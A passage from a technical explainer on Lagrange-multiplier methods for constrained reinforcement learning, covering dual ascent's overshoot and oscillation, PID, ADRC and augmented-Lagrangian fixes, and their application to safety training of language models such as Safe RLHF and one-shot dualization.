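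The difficulty is likely to be common, because constrained reinforcement-learning problems often require a policy that randomizes, while ordinary ones always have an optimal policy that doesn't. When randomness is required, the correct multiplier must leave several policies tied. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) make the related point in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that constrained Markov decision processes belong to a class of problems that no reward function fixed over time can express.

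Dual ascent does solve the patrol task on average over time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps acting while λ keeps updating, its long-run averages meet every constraint with probability one, and its average reward is close to the best possible. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements. In their simulation, the agent either left the first region at once or stayed there for a whole stretch, and switching between these behaviours brought its average share of time there to a third. No individual policy met the requirements. The guarantee therefore covers the whole sequence of policies, and if the process stops at an arbitrary step, the policy at that step may be unsafe.

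One solution is to make the multiplier λ an input to the policy. The agent trains on many values of λ, which isn't updated during training, and learns how to act for each. After deployment, software keeps updating λ based on the agent's recent behaviour. In a test where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs met all four requirements. Another option is to store every policy from the training run and pick among them at random, but this is impractical for large networks.

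Developers of language models usually release one frozen set of parameters, without a multiplier that continues to adjust. If training ends during a swing above the limit, users get a model that exceeds the limit, even if the average over the whole run was within it. A developer therefore has to measure whether the particular version that will be released stays within the limit. Where every violation does harm, an agent that is unsafe for a while can't make up for it by being extra safe later, although this would satisfy the guarantee.

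### The dispute over fixed penalties

When a requirement is non-negotiable, Ramirez and colleagues argue against using a fixed coefficient to avoid these complications. They object that the coefficient is hard to tune and that a weighted sum lets training trade away the requirement. A language model that must never produce unsafe responses may end up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, even though its developers never said this trade was acceptable.

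No fixed coefficient works in their cosine problem, not even the correct multiplier. For a limit of 0.6, the correct multiplier is 0.75, but fixing the coefficient at 0.75 gives a sine of 1. A changing multiplier recovered the right x for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only with a heavily damped update. Plain dual ascent oscillates on this problem without settling, so the example supports constrained methods in general more than it supports the basic rule.

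Their experiments with trained models give mixed support. In their classification task, 70% of predictions had to fall in one class. The closest fixed coefficient produced 76%, with an accuracy of 74%, while the multiplier runs that hit 70% had an accuracy of 80%. The seven-run search on the network that had to lose at least half its parameters is weaker evidence. One of the first two runs left 25% of the parameters and had a training accuracy of 99.97%, so a developer who needed only to meet the limit could have stopped there. The coefficient that the search eventually found gave a training accuracy of 99.99%.

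Ramirez and colleagues concede several points to fixed penalties:

- They fit standard training software and need no extra machinery.
- With moderate tuning, they are often good enough.
- They suit soft preferences, for which no natural limit exists.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and the methods bring settings of their own.
- A model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data.

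They reply that the last two difficulties are reasons to improve constrained methods, and that a fixed penalty doesn't make safety carry over to new data either. In their two timing tests, runs with a multiplier took only 5.2% and 1.6% longer than those with a fixed coefficient.

Tessler and colleagues compared learned and fixed coefficients on six simulated robots, with average motor force limited to 25% on their scale. They tried fixed values of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows their learned coefficient beside the fixed value that earned the most reward while staying within the limit.

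| Robot | Learned λ: force | Learned λ: reward | Best fixed λ | Force | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 73 | 100 | 2.4% | 12 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 592 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,139 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 866 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606 | none met the limit | – | – |
| Cheetah | 26.7% | 1,547 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,032 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012 |

Training with the learned coefficient ended near or below the limit on all six robots, which no single fixed value achieved, but it was slightly over the limit on three of them. On the walker, training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times the reward, so the multiplier made both results worse. The fixed values tested were far apart, with none between 0.00001 and 0.1, and a finer search might well have found better ones.

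For safety, the best argument for a fixed coefficient is that it can't fall. A multiplier falls whenever the measured cost is below the limit, even if the measurement is wrong. But a fixed coefficient can still lose influence. Tessler and colleagues note that the total reward grows as a reinforcement-learning agent improves, so a penalty heavy enough to matter late in training may at first outweigh the reward and leave the agent stuck in a poor policy. A lighter penalty may have too little influence by the end. A multiplier would then rise if the measured cost exceeded the limit.

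## Overshoot and delay: why a correct multiplier can still fall too far

A Lagrange multiplier updated by dual ascent responds late because it is a running total of past excess minus past slack. Stooke and colleagues point out that control engineers call this integral control. After a long violation, the multiplier stays large until enough slack has built up to cancel the total. It shrinks during a long stretch of slack, so it is still small when the cost climbs back over the limit.

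### The worked example in continuous time

The earlier runs of dual ascent hid this delay, because the model reached its best x after every change in λ. In real training the model and λ change together. Suppose x moves up the slope of its objective, 4x − x² − λx, while λ follows dual ascent with a limit of 1 and a step size of 25:

x′ = 4 − 2x − λ

λ′ = 25(x − 1)

The prime marks a rate of change over time. The run starts at λ = 0 and x = 2, where training without a penalty ends up. The right-hand columns of the table show the same run with a correction that is explained below.

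| Time | Cost, dual ascent | λ, dual ascent | Cost, corrected | λ, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 5.48 | 0.99 | 2.45 |
| 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.05 | 0.96 | 2.01 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 1.64 | 1.00 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Under dual ascent, λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks at 5.48 just as the cost comes down to the limit. That is well above the correct value of 2, so the cost keeps falling, to 0.47. While the cost is below the limit, λ falls, reaching its lowest point of 0.17 just as the cost comes back up to the limit. λ is now too low, so the cost rises to 1.28 before λ has increased enough to bring it back down. The swings shrink with each cycle until λ settles at 2 and the cost settles at the limit.

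The penalty almost vanishes for a while, even though the measurement is exact, the update has the right sign and the limit is reachable. λ falls only while the cost is below the limit, so this isn't drift in the strict sense. The harm comes just afterwards, when the cost exceeds the limit but λ is still low. At time 1.1, the cost is already 16% too high and λ is 0.36, less than a fifth of the value needed to hold the cost at the limit.

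Combining the two equations gives

x″ + 2x′ + 25(x − 1) = 0

which is Platt and Barr's weight on a spring, here with stiffness 25 and friction 2. With so little friction, it swings. A step size of 1 instead of 25 would stop the swings, but the cost would still be 10% above the limit at time 3.9. Adding up the excess over the whole run gives 2.0 for this slow version and 0.37 for the oscillating one, so slowing the multiplier down trades one kind of violation for another.

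The corrected run adds a term proportional to the current excess, so the coefficient becomes λ = S + 8(x − 1), where S is the running total that dual ascent would keep. This raises the friction from 2 to 10 and leaves the stiffness unchanged. λ starts at 8 because the excess is already large, then decreases as the cost falls. The cost dips to 0.96, then rises back to the limit without exceeding it again. The total excess drops to 0.10. The added term's strength, 8, is the smallest that removes the oscillation completely.

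### PID multipliers

The corrected rule is most of a PID controller, the device that runs many industrial thermostats and motors. The letters stand for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement. If the cost has fallen, ∂ is zero, so the ∂ term resists increases in cost without holding back decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves dual ascent.

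The integral term cannot be removed, because a penalty that depends only on the present excess is zero when there is no excess. With only a proportional term of strength 8, x in the worked example settles at 1.2, which is 20% above the limit. The derivative term allows λ to rise before the cost crosses the limit.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot with plain dual ascent in most Safety Gym tasks. In one of the harder tasks, where a four-legged robot has to reach buttons, adding a proportional term removed the oscillation at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200. In four tasks with different robots, the proportional term also reduced the total excess cost over a whole run for every integral strength below 0.1. In a further test, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

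A very fast integral term also suppressed the cost oscillations in the paper's tests, contrary to what the worked example would suggest, but it reduced reward. λ swung between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot could learn the task only while the penalty was light. Combining a moderate integral term with a proportional one kept λ fairly steady and let the robot learn throughout.

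*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where the running total can grow much faster than it can shrink. A simulated car had to stay more than two metres behind another with a probability of 99.9%. An unsafe starting policy can miss this target by a wide margin, which adds a large amount to the total at each step. But no policy can be more than 100% safe, so the total can shrink by at most 0.001 per step. If it overshoots by 1, it takes at least a thousand steps to recover, and meanwhile the car drives far too cautiously.

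The remedy was to stop adding to the total while the shortfall is above a cut-off, and to add only a fraction of the shortfall when it is in an intermediate band. In the simulation, this version met both the 90% and 99.9% safety targets without periodic oscillation. Two purely proportional penalties missed both targets. Dual ascent roughly met them, but it oscillated at 90% and earned less reward.

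The cut-off weakens the guarantee that λ keeps rising until the limit is met. In the worked example, with a proportional strength of 3, a cut-off of 0.2 and a starting point of x = 2, the cost falls to 1.4 and stays there. The excess, 0.4, is above the cut-off, so the total never grows and λ remains at 1.2. This technique therefore needs a proportional term strong enough to bring the excess below the cut-off by itself.

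### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy changes the training loss. The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the usual terms:

loss = −reward + λ(cost − d) + (ρ/2)(cost − d)²

This form applies to a condition that must hold exactly. For an upper limit, the last two terms become [max(0, λ + ρ(cost − d))² − λ²]/(2ρ), so that the squared term doesn't penalize a model for being safer than required. Both versions update λ by dual ascent, usually with ρ as the step size.

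The slope of the squared term is ρ(cost − d) times the slope of the cost. The model therefore trains as if the coefficient on the cost were λ + ρ(cost − d), which is dual ascent plus a proportional term of strength ρ. With ρ = 8 and the same running total, the worked example gives exactly the corrected columns of the table. The extra penalty that Platt and Barr used to damp oscillations in their network works the same way.

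Stooke and colleagues prefer their version because it doesn't change the training loss. They also object that the squared penalty adds a curvature term that might reduce the damping. Their own equations also contain that term, inside λ, so in continuous time the choice between the two methods is mainly a matter of convenience. In a training run, the two methods can differ in how noisy the cost estimate is and how often it is updated.

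### Why momentum and restarts don't help

Developers often use standard optimizers to steady a parameter, and many of these use momentum, which carries part of each past update into the next. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* why momentum can make a multiplier's oscillations worse. λ is already a total of past violations, and momentum keeps it rising for some time after the cost has dropped below the limit, which adds to the delay.

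Their rule, νPI (the first letter is the Greek nu), smooths the proportional term instead:

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)(cost − d)

λ = λ₀ + κ_p × ξ + κ_i × (sum of all past values of cost − d)

followed by the usual floor at zero. With ν = 0 this is an ordinary proportional-integral controller. With larger ν, the proportional term responds to a moving average of the excess, so a single noisy measurement matters less. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that particular settings reproduce the two classic forms of momentum.

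One test of the νPI update rule used a problem with a known answer, separating two classes of data points by the widest possible margin, where each point has its own multiplier. Each optimizer used the best settings found by a grid search. After 5,000 steps, only νPI had converged to the correct multipliers. All the methods classified the training data perfectly, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have seen no difference between them.

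Sohrabi and colleagues also warn about dual restarts, an earlier remedy that resets λ to zero as soon as the cost is below the limit. Restarts are meant to avoid enforcing a constraint longer than necessary. But a noisy cost estimate can dip below the limit by chance, and a real dip may be temporary.

In the worked example, the cost reaches the limit at time 0.36 and the restart removes the whole penalty. The cost then climbs to 1.30 before λ has grown enough to bring it back to the limit, where λ is reset to zero and the cycle repeats. Plain dual ascent eventually settles, but with restarts the cost keeps moving between 1 and 1.30 and averages 1.19. A restart suits a constraint that the model would satisfy without any penalty. Where safety conflicts with reward, the correct multiplier is positive, so resetting it to zero is a mistake.

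### Disturbance rejection and a moving limit

PID gains that suit one task may not suit another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a technique called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which makes two changes. The first replaces the limit with a reference r that starts at the current cost and glides down to d:

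r″ = −2c × r′ − c² × (r − d)

The second estimates everything other than λ that is pushing the cost up or down, such as progress on the task, and treats it as one disturbance, f̂. The multiplier is then

λ = k_p(cost − r) + k_d(cost′ − r′) + f̂ − r″

The estimate f̂ depends on the cost's rate of change and on past values of λ. Written out in full, the rule is a PID controller with linked gains. It steers toward r instead of d and includes r″ as a small correction.

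Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with four reinforcement-learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. It had the lowest violation rate during training in all eight combinations. With PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update, the rate on a car-pushing task was 68% for dual ascent, 62% for PID and 42% for ADRC. The ADRC rates ranged from 29% to 71%, so these runs were still far from safe during training.

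The final policy matters more when developers finish training a model before releasing it. On a swimming robot trained with PPO, the final violation rate was 14%, compared with 28% under PID, at almost the same reward. With a second algorithm, the rate was 12% instead of 38%, and the reward was higher.

The method is meant to reduce tuning, but the rule still needs some. On one task with PPO, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 63% as c varied between 0.05 and 0.25, and changing k_p from 0.01 to 1 moved it from 20% to 70%. Also, while the cost follows r, the controller's error is small or zero even though the cost is above the real limit. If the cost is neither rising nor falling at the start, r needs about 6.6/c units of time to close 99% of the gap, and a run that stops earlier will have been trained toward a looser limit than the designer chose.

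### Averages and the final checkpoint

The guarantee for the patrol task covered only the average over a run, as many convergence proofs for multipliers do. One line of algebra shows why such a guarantee is easy to get. If λ starts at zero, adding up the dual ascent rule over T steps gives

average of (cost − d) ≤ λ_T / (ηT)

where λ_T is the final multiplier. As long as λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, so the average cost ends up at or below the limit. The order of the costs doesn't matter. A model whose cost alternates between 0 and 2 forever, with a limit of 1, satisfies this guarantee, yet half of its checkpoints have twice the permitted cost.

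The oscillating example has the same problem. The average cost between times 0.36 and 1.64 is 0.92, which is within the limit, but a developer who saved the model at time 1.28 would release one with a cost of 1.28.

A last-iterate guarantee covers the final model itself. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a standard example to show how the two kinds of guarantee differ. When each side's update depends only on the other side's value, simultaneous ascent and descent spiral away from the solution. If the step size times the strength of the coupling is 0.1, each step increases the distance from the solution by about 0.5%, and after a thousand steps the distance is about 145 times as large.

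Optimistic updates counter this by predicting the next gradient. In its plain form, the rule for λ uses twice the current excess minus the previous one:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[2Δ_t − Δ_{t−1}])

This equals the ordinary step plus η times the latest change in cost. Ignoring the floor, the steps add up to a running total of the excess plus a term proportional to the present excess. An optimistic multiplier is therefore a proportional-integral controller with equal proportional and integral strengths, and Sohrabi and colleagues list the optimistic method as a special case of νPI. Li and colleagues' full algorithm also applies a prediction step to the model. Their practical version for language models uses the corrected excess to update the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself, which keeps λ positive without a floor.

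The paper proves that, with suitable step sizes, the distance from the model and multiplier to the correct pair shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires that at least one policy is below the limit by some margin, that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every possible response some probability, and that training includes a KL penalty. It also assumes completely general policies. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the final model ends up within some distance of the solution, which depends on estimation and approximation errors, so the model can still be above the limit. The paper also reports a test on a language model with deliberately large step sizes.

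### A separate multiplier for every state

A single λ applies the same weight in every state. A robot may need a heavy penalty next to an obstacle and none in open space, so some methods train a second neural network to output a multiplier for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that these multipliers oscillate more than a single multiplier does.

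They give two reasons. First, a network generalizes, so raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby. Second, as the policy changes, the robot visits different states, and training on those can erase the penalty for a hazard the robot no longer visits, even though the hazard is just as dangerous as before. The safety term then loses weight in the states that need it, while its average over the states in the training data may look adequate.

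Their method, ALaM, combines the augmented Lagrangian with a different way to train the multiplier network. Dual ascent on the network's parameters doesn't produce the intended change in its outputs, because one parameter affects many states at once. ALaM first calculates what the multiplier for each sampled state s should become,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) is the expected future cost from that state, and then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. Whenever the overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, the software raises ρ by 1%, up to a cap of 5.

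In this formula the limit is zero and the cost can't be negative, so no multiplier can fall. This would keep the safety term from falling, apart from errors in the fit, but it would also make the robot more and more cautious. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1 for their experiments, which lets multipliers fall again.

On eight simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each, ALaM balanced reward and cost better overall than the other methods tested, which included single multipliers with and without PID. Replacing its regression with dual ascent increased the oscillation. The convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent any function exactly. Deep networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for ALaM is mainly experimental.

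### A comparison on eight tasks

The tests above come from researchers who were proposing a new rule. Spoor and colleagues, who weren't proposing one, compared a fixed coefficient, dual ascent and a PID multiplier on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks a simple robot moves around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot has to stay below a speed limit. They tested each rule at two cost limits per task, with ten seeds at each limit, for a total of 480 runs. Another 2,000 runs mapped the trade-off.

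The table comes from the version revised in March 2026. Each cell gives the average cost and, after the slash, the average reward over the last 5% of training. Bold marks a cost above the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 / 43.4 | 9.6 / 42.4 | 4.1 / 41.3 |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 / 45.2 | 19.9 / 41.8 | 23.4 / 46.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 / 5.8 | 9.1 / 6.6 | **27.5** / 22.3 |
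| Goal | 25 | **25.5** / 23.8 | **25.5** / 22.8 | **30.8** / 24.7 |
| Button | 10 | **11.4** / 0.3 | 7.8 / 0.5 | **15.6** / 3.8 |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 / 3.8 | **26.7** / 5.6 | 24.9 / 5.4 |
| Push | 10 | **11.9** / 0.9 | 8.9 / 0.6 | **10.7** / 2.0 |
| Push | 25 | **28.1** / 5.0 | **25.4** / 4.4 | 20.4 / 5.5 |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 / 1,292 | 24.5 / 1,683 | **26.6** / 1,444 |
| Hopper | 400 | **429** / 1,980 | 358 / 1,683 | 347 / 1,713 |
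| Walker | 25 | 3.0 / 2,669 | 22.6 / 3,128 | **29.8** / 3,132 |
| Walker | 400 | **410** / 4,334 | 382 / 3,400 | **418** / 4,089 |
| Cheetah | 25 | 4.8 / 2,862 | 22.3 / 2,746 | 16.8 / 2,965 |
| Cheetah | 400 | 284 / 4,089 | 315 / 2,940 | 387 / 3,366 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 / −2,602 | **27.8** / 3,387 | 18.6 / 3,332 |
| Ant | 400 | **506** / 4,023 | 323 / 2,727 | 377 / 2,204 |

No rule was best in every setting. Dual ascent met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and the other two rules in 9 each. Among the rules that met the limit, dual ascent earned the most reward in seven settings, PID in six and the fixed coefficient in two. All three exceeded the limit of 25 on the Goal task (SafetyPointGoal1). The ranking often changed between two limits on the same task. Dual ascent's worst average was 11% over the limit, while PID averaged 27.5 on Goal with a limit of 10, nearly three times the limit.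 PID also earned more than three times as much reward there as the other rules, so anyone who compared only reward would have picked it.

This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They set the proportional and integral strengths (K_P and K_I) to 0.0001 and the derivative strength (K_D) to zero. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional strengths of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, so the proportional term contributed almost nothing in Spoor and colleagues' test. The integral strength was also 350 times smaller than the step size for dual ascent.

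A rough calculation suggests that the multiplier may well have risen too slowly on the Goal task. At an excess of 17.5, each update adds 0.00175 to λ. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, the 1,750 updates in a full run would raise it from 1 to about 4, below the fixed coefficient of 4.67 for this limit, though larger violations early in the run would have added more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as evidence that PID often fails to beat dual ascent. In the ADRC experiments, by contrast, PID had a lower violation rate than dual ascent in seven of eight combinations.

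The fixed coefficients weren't ideal either. Spoor and colleagues read them off a smoothed curve, and for Circle with a limit of 25, the resulting coefficient gave a cost of 4.8, far lower than necessary.

Individual runs also varied a great deal. On Button with a limit of 25, the ten PID runs averaged 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so some must have been well above the limit even though the average met it. A developer normally trains and releases only one model, so Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the model has to meet. On Button, lowering the average by one standard deviation would mean aiming for a cost of about 16.5.

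## Multipliers in the safety training of language models

Software can count collisions in a robot simulator, but it has no direct way to measure harm in text. Before a multiplier can respond to harmful text, developers have to build a harm score and decide which value counts as safe. Dai and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which they describe as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback. Most of the later work described below reuses its data, scoring models or rule for updating λ.

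### Separate labels and a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues started from a version of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their evaluation prompts. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violation, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, they ranked a full, well-organized answer higher for helpfulness and a refusal that mentioned the legal risks higher for harmlessness.

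Ranking helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each response a score, and the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

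1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and a limit on its average score would be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues solved this by training the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings. An extra term in its loss pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below, so that zero marks the boundary. In tests, the first cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side, and the cost models from the next two rounds put 84.5% and 85.9% there.

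### Three rounds of training

Ideally, every response would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead, which lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. They trained the model with PPO on

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps the total weight constant. The cost gets half of it when λ is 1 and 9% when λ is 0.1. Two other terms, a KL penalty and a term for reproducing the original fine-tuning examples, have weights that don't depend on λ. The software updates λ by comparing a moving average of recent costs with the limit.

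| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Step size for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

Dai and colleagues started each round with the model from the previous round. They collected new responses and labels, retrained both scoring models and ran reinforcement learning again. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model with prompts designed to elicit harmful text, and added the successful kinds of attack to the training prompts. Some early failures were only partly unsafe. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then discussed which weapons would be suitable.

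Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also preferred the final model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The multiplier contributed to this improvement, but so did new data, the attack prompts and a stricter limit. It is unclear how much of the drop in harmful responses was due to the multiplier, because the comparison with seven fixed weights was based on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses, not on this harm rate.

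### A multiplier that recovers slowly

The update rule in Safe RLHF differs from ordinary dual ascent. It changes the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is the step size. The extra factor λ appears because the slope of λ(cost − limit) with respect to ln λ is λ(cost − limit). This makes a small λ very slow to change. For small steps, λ moves by about α × λ² × (average cost − limit). At λ = 1 this equals the dual ascent step. At λ = 0.1 it is a hundred times smaller, and at λ = 0.01 ten thousand times smaller.

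The table shows how many updates λ takes to reach 1 under each rule when the average cost stays 1 above the limit and the step size is 0.04.

| Starting λ | Dual ascent | Safe RLHF rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 227 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 2,478 |

The same factor also slows λ's fall, which gives some protection during a short stretch of slack, but problems arise after a long one. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the average cost stays 1 below the limit for 1,000 updates. Under dual ascent, λ reaches zero after 25 updates and stays there. Under the Safe RLHF rule, it falls to 0.5 after about 25 updates, 0.1 after about 225 and 0.024 after 1,000.

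If a new set of attack prompts then pushes the average cost to 1 above the limit, dual ascent restores λ to 1 in 25 updates. The Safe RLHF rule takes about 1,000, as many as the slack lasted, because 1/λ behaves like a running total of past slack, with no upper bound. Halfway through this recovery, λ is only about 0.05, so the cost gets less than 5% of the weight even though the model is well over the limit. A plot of λ would show it rising throughout, as designed.

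Dai and colleagues reset λ to 0.5 or 1 at the start of each round, so slack from one round could not delay the response to the next round's attack prompts. A developer who ran one long training session wouldn't have this protection. Removing the factor λ from the update step would also reduce the delay, since λ would climb from 0.01 to 1 in 116 updates instead of 2,478. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, kept the original rule, including the factor.

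### Targets for rewards that stop being useful

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses multipliers to prevent a different failure, in which raising a reward score past some point makes the text worse. The multipliers are meant to bring each score up to that point and no further.

The experiment used GPT-2, trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the experiment used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity. None of these measures concerns harm, so the experiment is evidence about multipliers in language models but not about safety.

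To find the turning points, they trained models to maximize one reward at a time without a KL penalty. Quality rose, then fell as the reward kept increasing. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and took its highest point as the pair of targets. This pair differed from the two separate turning points and gave better results in training.

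The two most successful versions reversed the usual roles of reward and penalty. They kept the model as close as possible to the reference model it started from and used multipliers to make sure that the rewards reached their targets. One version required each reward to at least reach its target, and the intent score kept rising past its target. The other required each reward to equal its target, so its multipliers could turn negative and push a score back down. This second version performed slightly better. If a developer handled a safety score this way, a falling multiplier would pull the model back toward the reference model rather than toward more helpfulness. Whether that is an improvement depends on how safe the reference model is.

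Noisy measurements made the multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues bounded them. They passed each raw multiplier through a smooth function that flattens at the ends of its range, which is 0 to 1 or, for exact targets, −1 to 1 (the hyperbolic tangent). A multiplier near the end of its range then responds slowly. With the hyperbolic tangent, a raw value of 3 gives a multiplier of 0.995, and the raw value has to fall to 0.55 before the multiplier halves. With a simple cut-off at 1, a fall of 0.5 is enough. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the method with a neural reward model, reported this delay in both directions and switched to a simple cut-off.

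PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, but its predictions are poor early in training. Software relying on them could treat a violated constraint as satisfied and move the multiplier the wrong way. Moskovitz and colleagues also replaced these predictions with the rewards the model actually received over the rest of each episode.

In five runs per method, the two best versions outperformed PPO with fixed weights, even though the search for good PPO weights used ten runs, as many as the search for the targets. The exact-target version also remained more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. But the targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% lower made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner, while targets 10% higher pushed the rewards beyond their useful range and reduced quality.

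Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the targets within a single run, using a search algorithm that adjusted them as the quality score changed. This used much less computation and performed well, though one search they show settled on a pair of targets that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall. They caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. Every version also needs an occasional trustworthy measurement of quality, which in real use would mean pausing training to ask people.

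### Calculating λ before training

A KL penalty makes it possible to find the multiplier without training the model at all. For a given λ, the best policy has an exact formula:

probability of a response ∝ (its probability under the reference model) × exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

where β is the KL coefficient. Putting this back into the objective gives the dual function, which dual ascent otherwise explores by repeated training:

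D(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln[average over responses of exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)] + λ × limit

The inner average runs over responses from the reference model, so a developer can sample those responses once, score them and find the correct λ, which under this sign convention minimizes D. The function is convex, and its slope is the limit minus the expected cost at that λ, so a simple search can find this minimum.

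In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model. The harmful one has reward 2 and cost 1, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost 0. With β = 1 and no safety penalty, the trained model would give the harmful response 88% of the time. If the cost limit is 0.2, the harmful response may appear at most 20% of the time. At that limit it is a quarter as likely as the refusal, so exp(2 − λ) = 0.25 and λ = 3.39, which can be calculated without any training.

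Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, tested the idea on the same Alpaca model as Dai and colleagues, using the reward and cost models that Dai's group had published. They scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated λ for eight safety requirements and fine-tuned a model once for each. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their requirements.

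Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the reference model, without reinforcement learning. They created the pairs by picking the preferred response at random, with odds that depended on each response's reward minus λ times its cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, their models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than ordinary DPO and the first-round Safe RLHF model.

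About 600 prompts were enough to give a stable value of λ, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the value came out too high for strict requirements. A small sample may contain hardly any of the very safe responses that the trained model would favour. Setting λ too high reduces helpfulness rather than safety.

Once frozen, λ can't fall, overshoot or oscillate during training, but it can't rise either. If fine-tuning works less well than the formula assumes and the model ends above its limit, nothing in the run will correct this. λ is also valid only for the prompts used to calculate it. In the two-response example, if users later send a prompt where the harmful response has a reward of 4 instead of 2, and λ is still 3.39, the model would give that response 65% of the time. Keeping it to 20% would take a λ of 5.39.

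Huang and colleagues prove that an error in the cost model makes the trained model miss its safety requirement by an amount proportional to that error. Their proof assumes that the best policy also meets the requirement according to the estimated cost model. A later paper on DPO calls this condition hard to verify. Predicted and measured safety match closely, but the same cost model produced both numbers, so the match doesn't show that the cost model is accurate.

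*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the same formula with the objectives swapped, maximizing safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness score. In a test where the policy chose between two candidate responses, the starting policy fell short of the minimum by 0.24, and the trained one met it on new data. The safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60 on the training data. With the objectives swapped, safety gains influence when the model is more helpful than required, because the multiplier on helpfulness falls. But the formula no longer limits harm, so the model will be only as safe as the required helpfulness allows.

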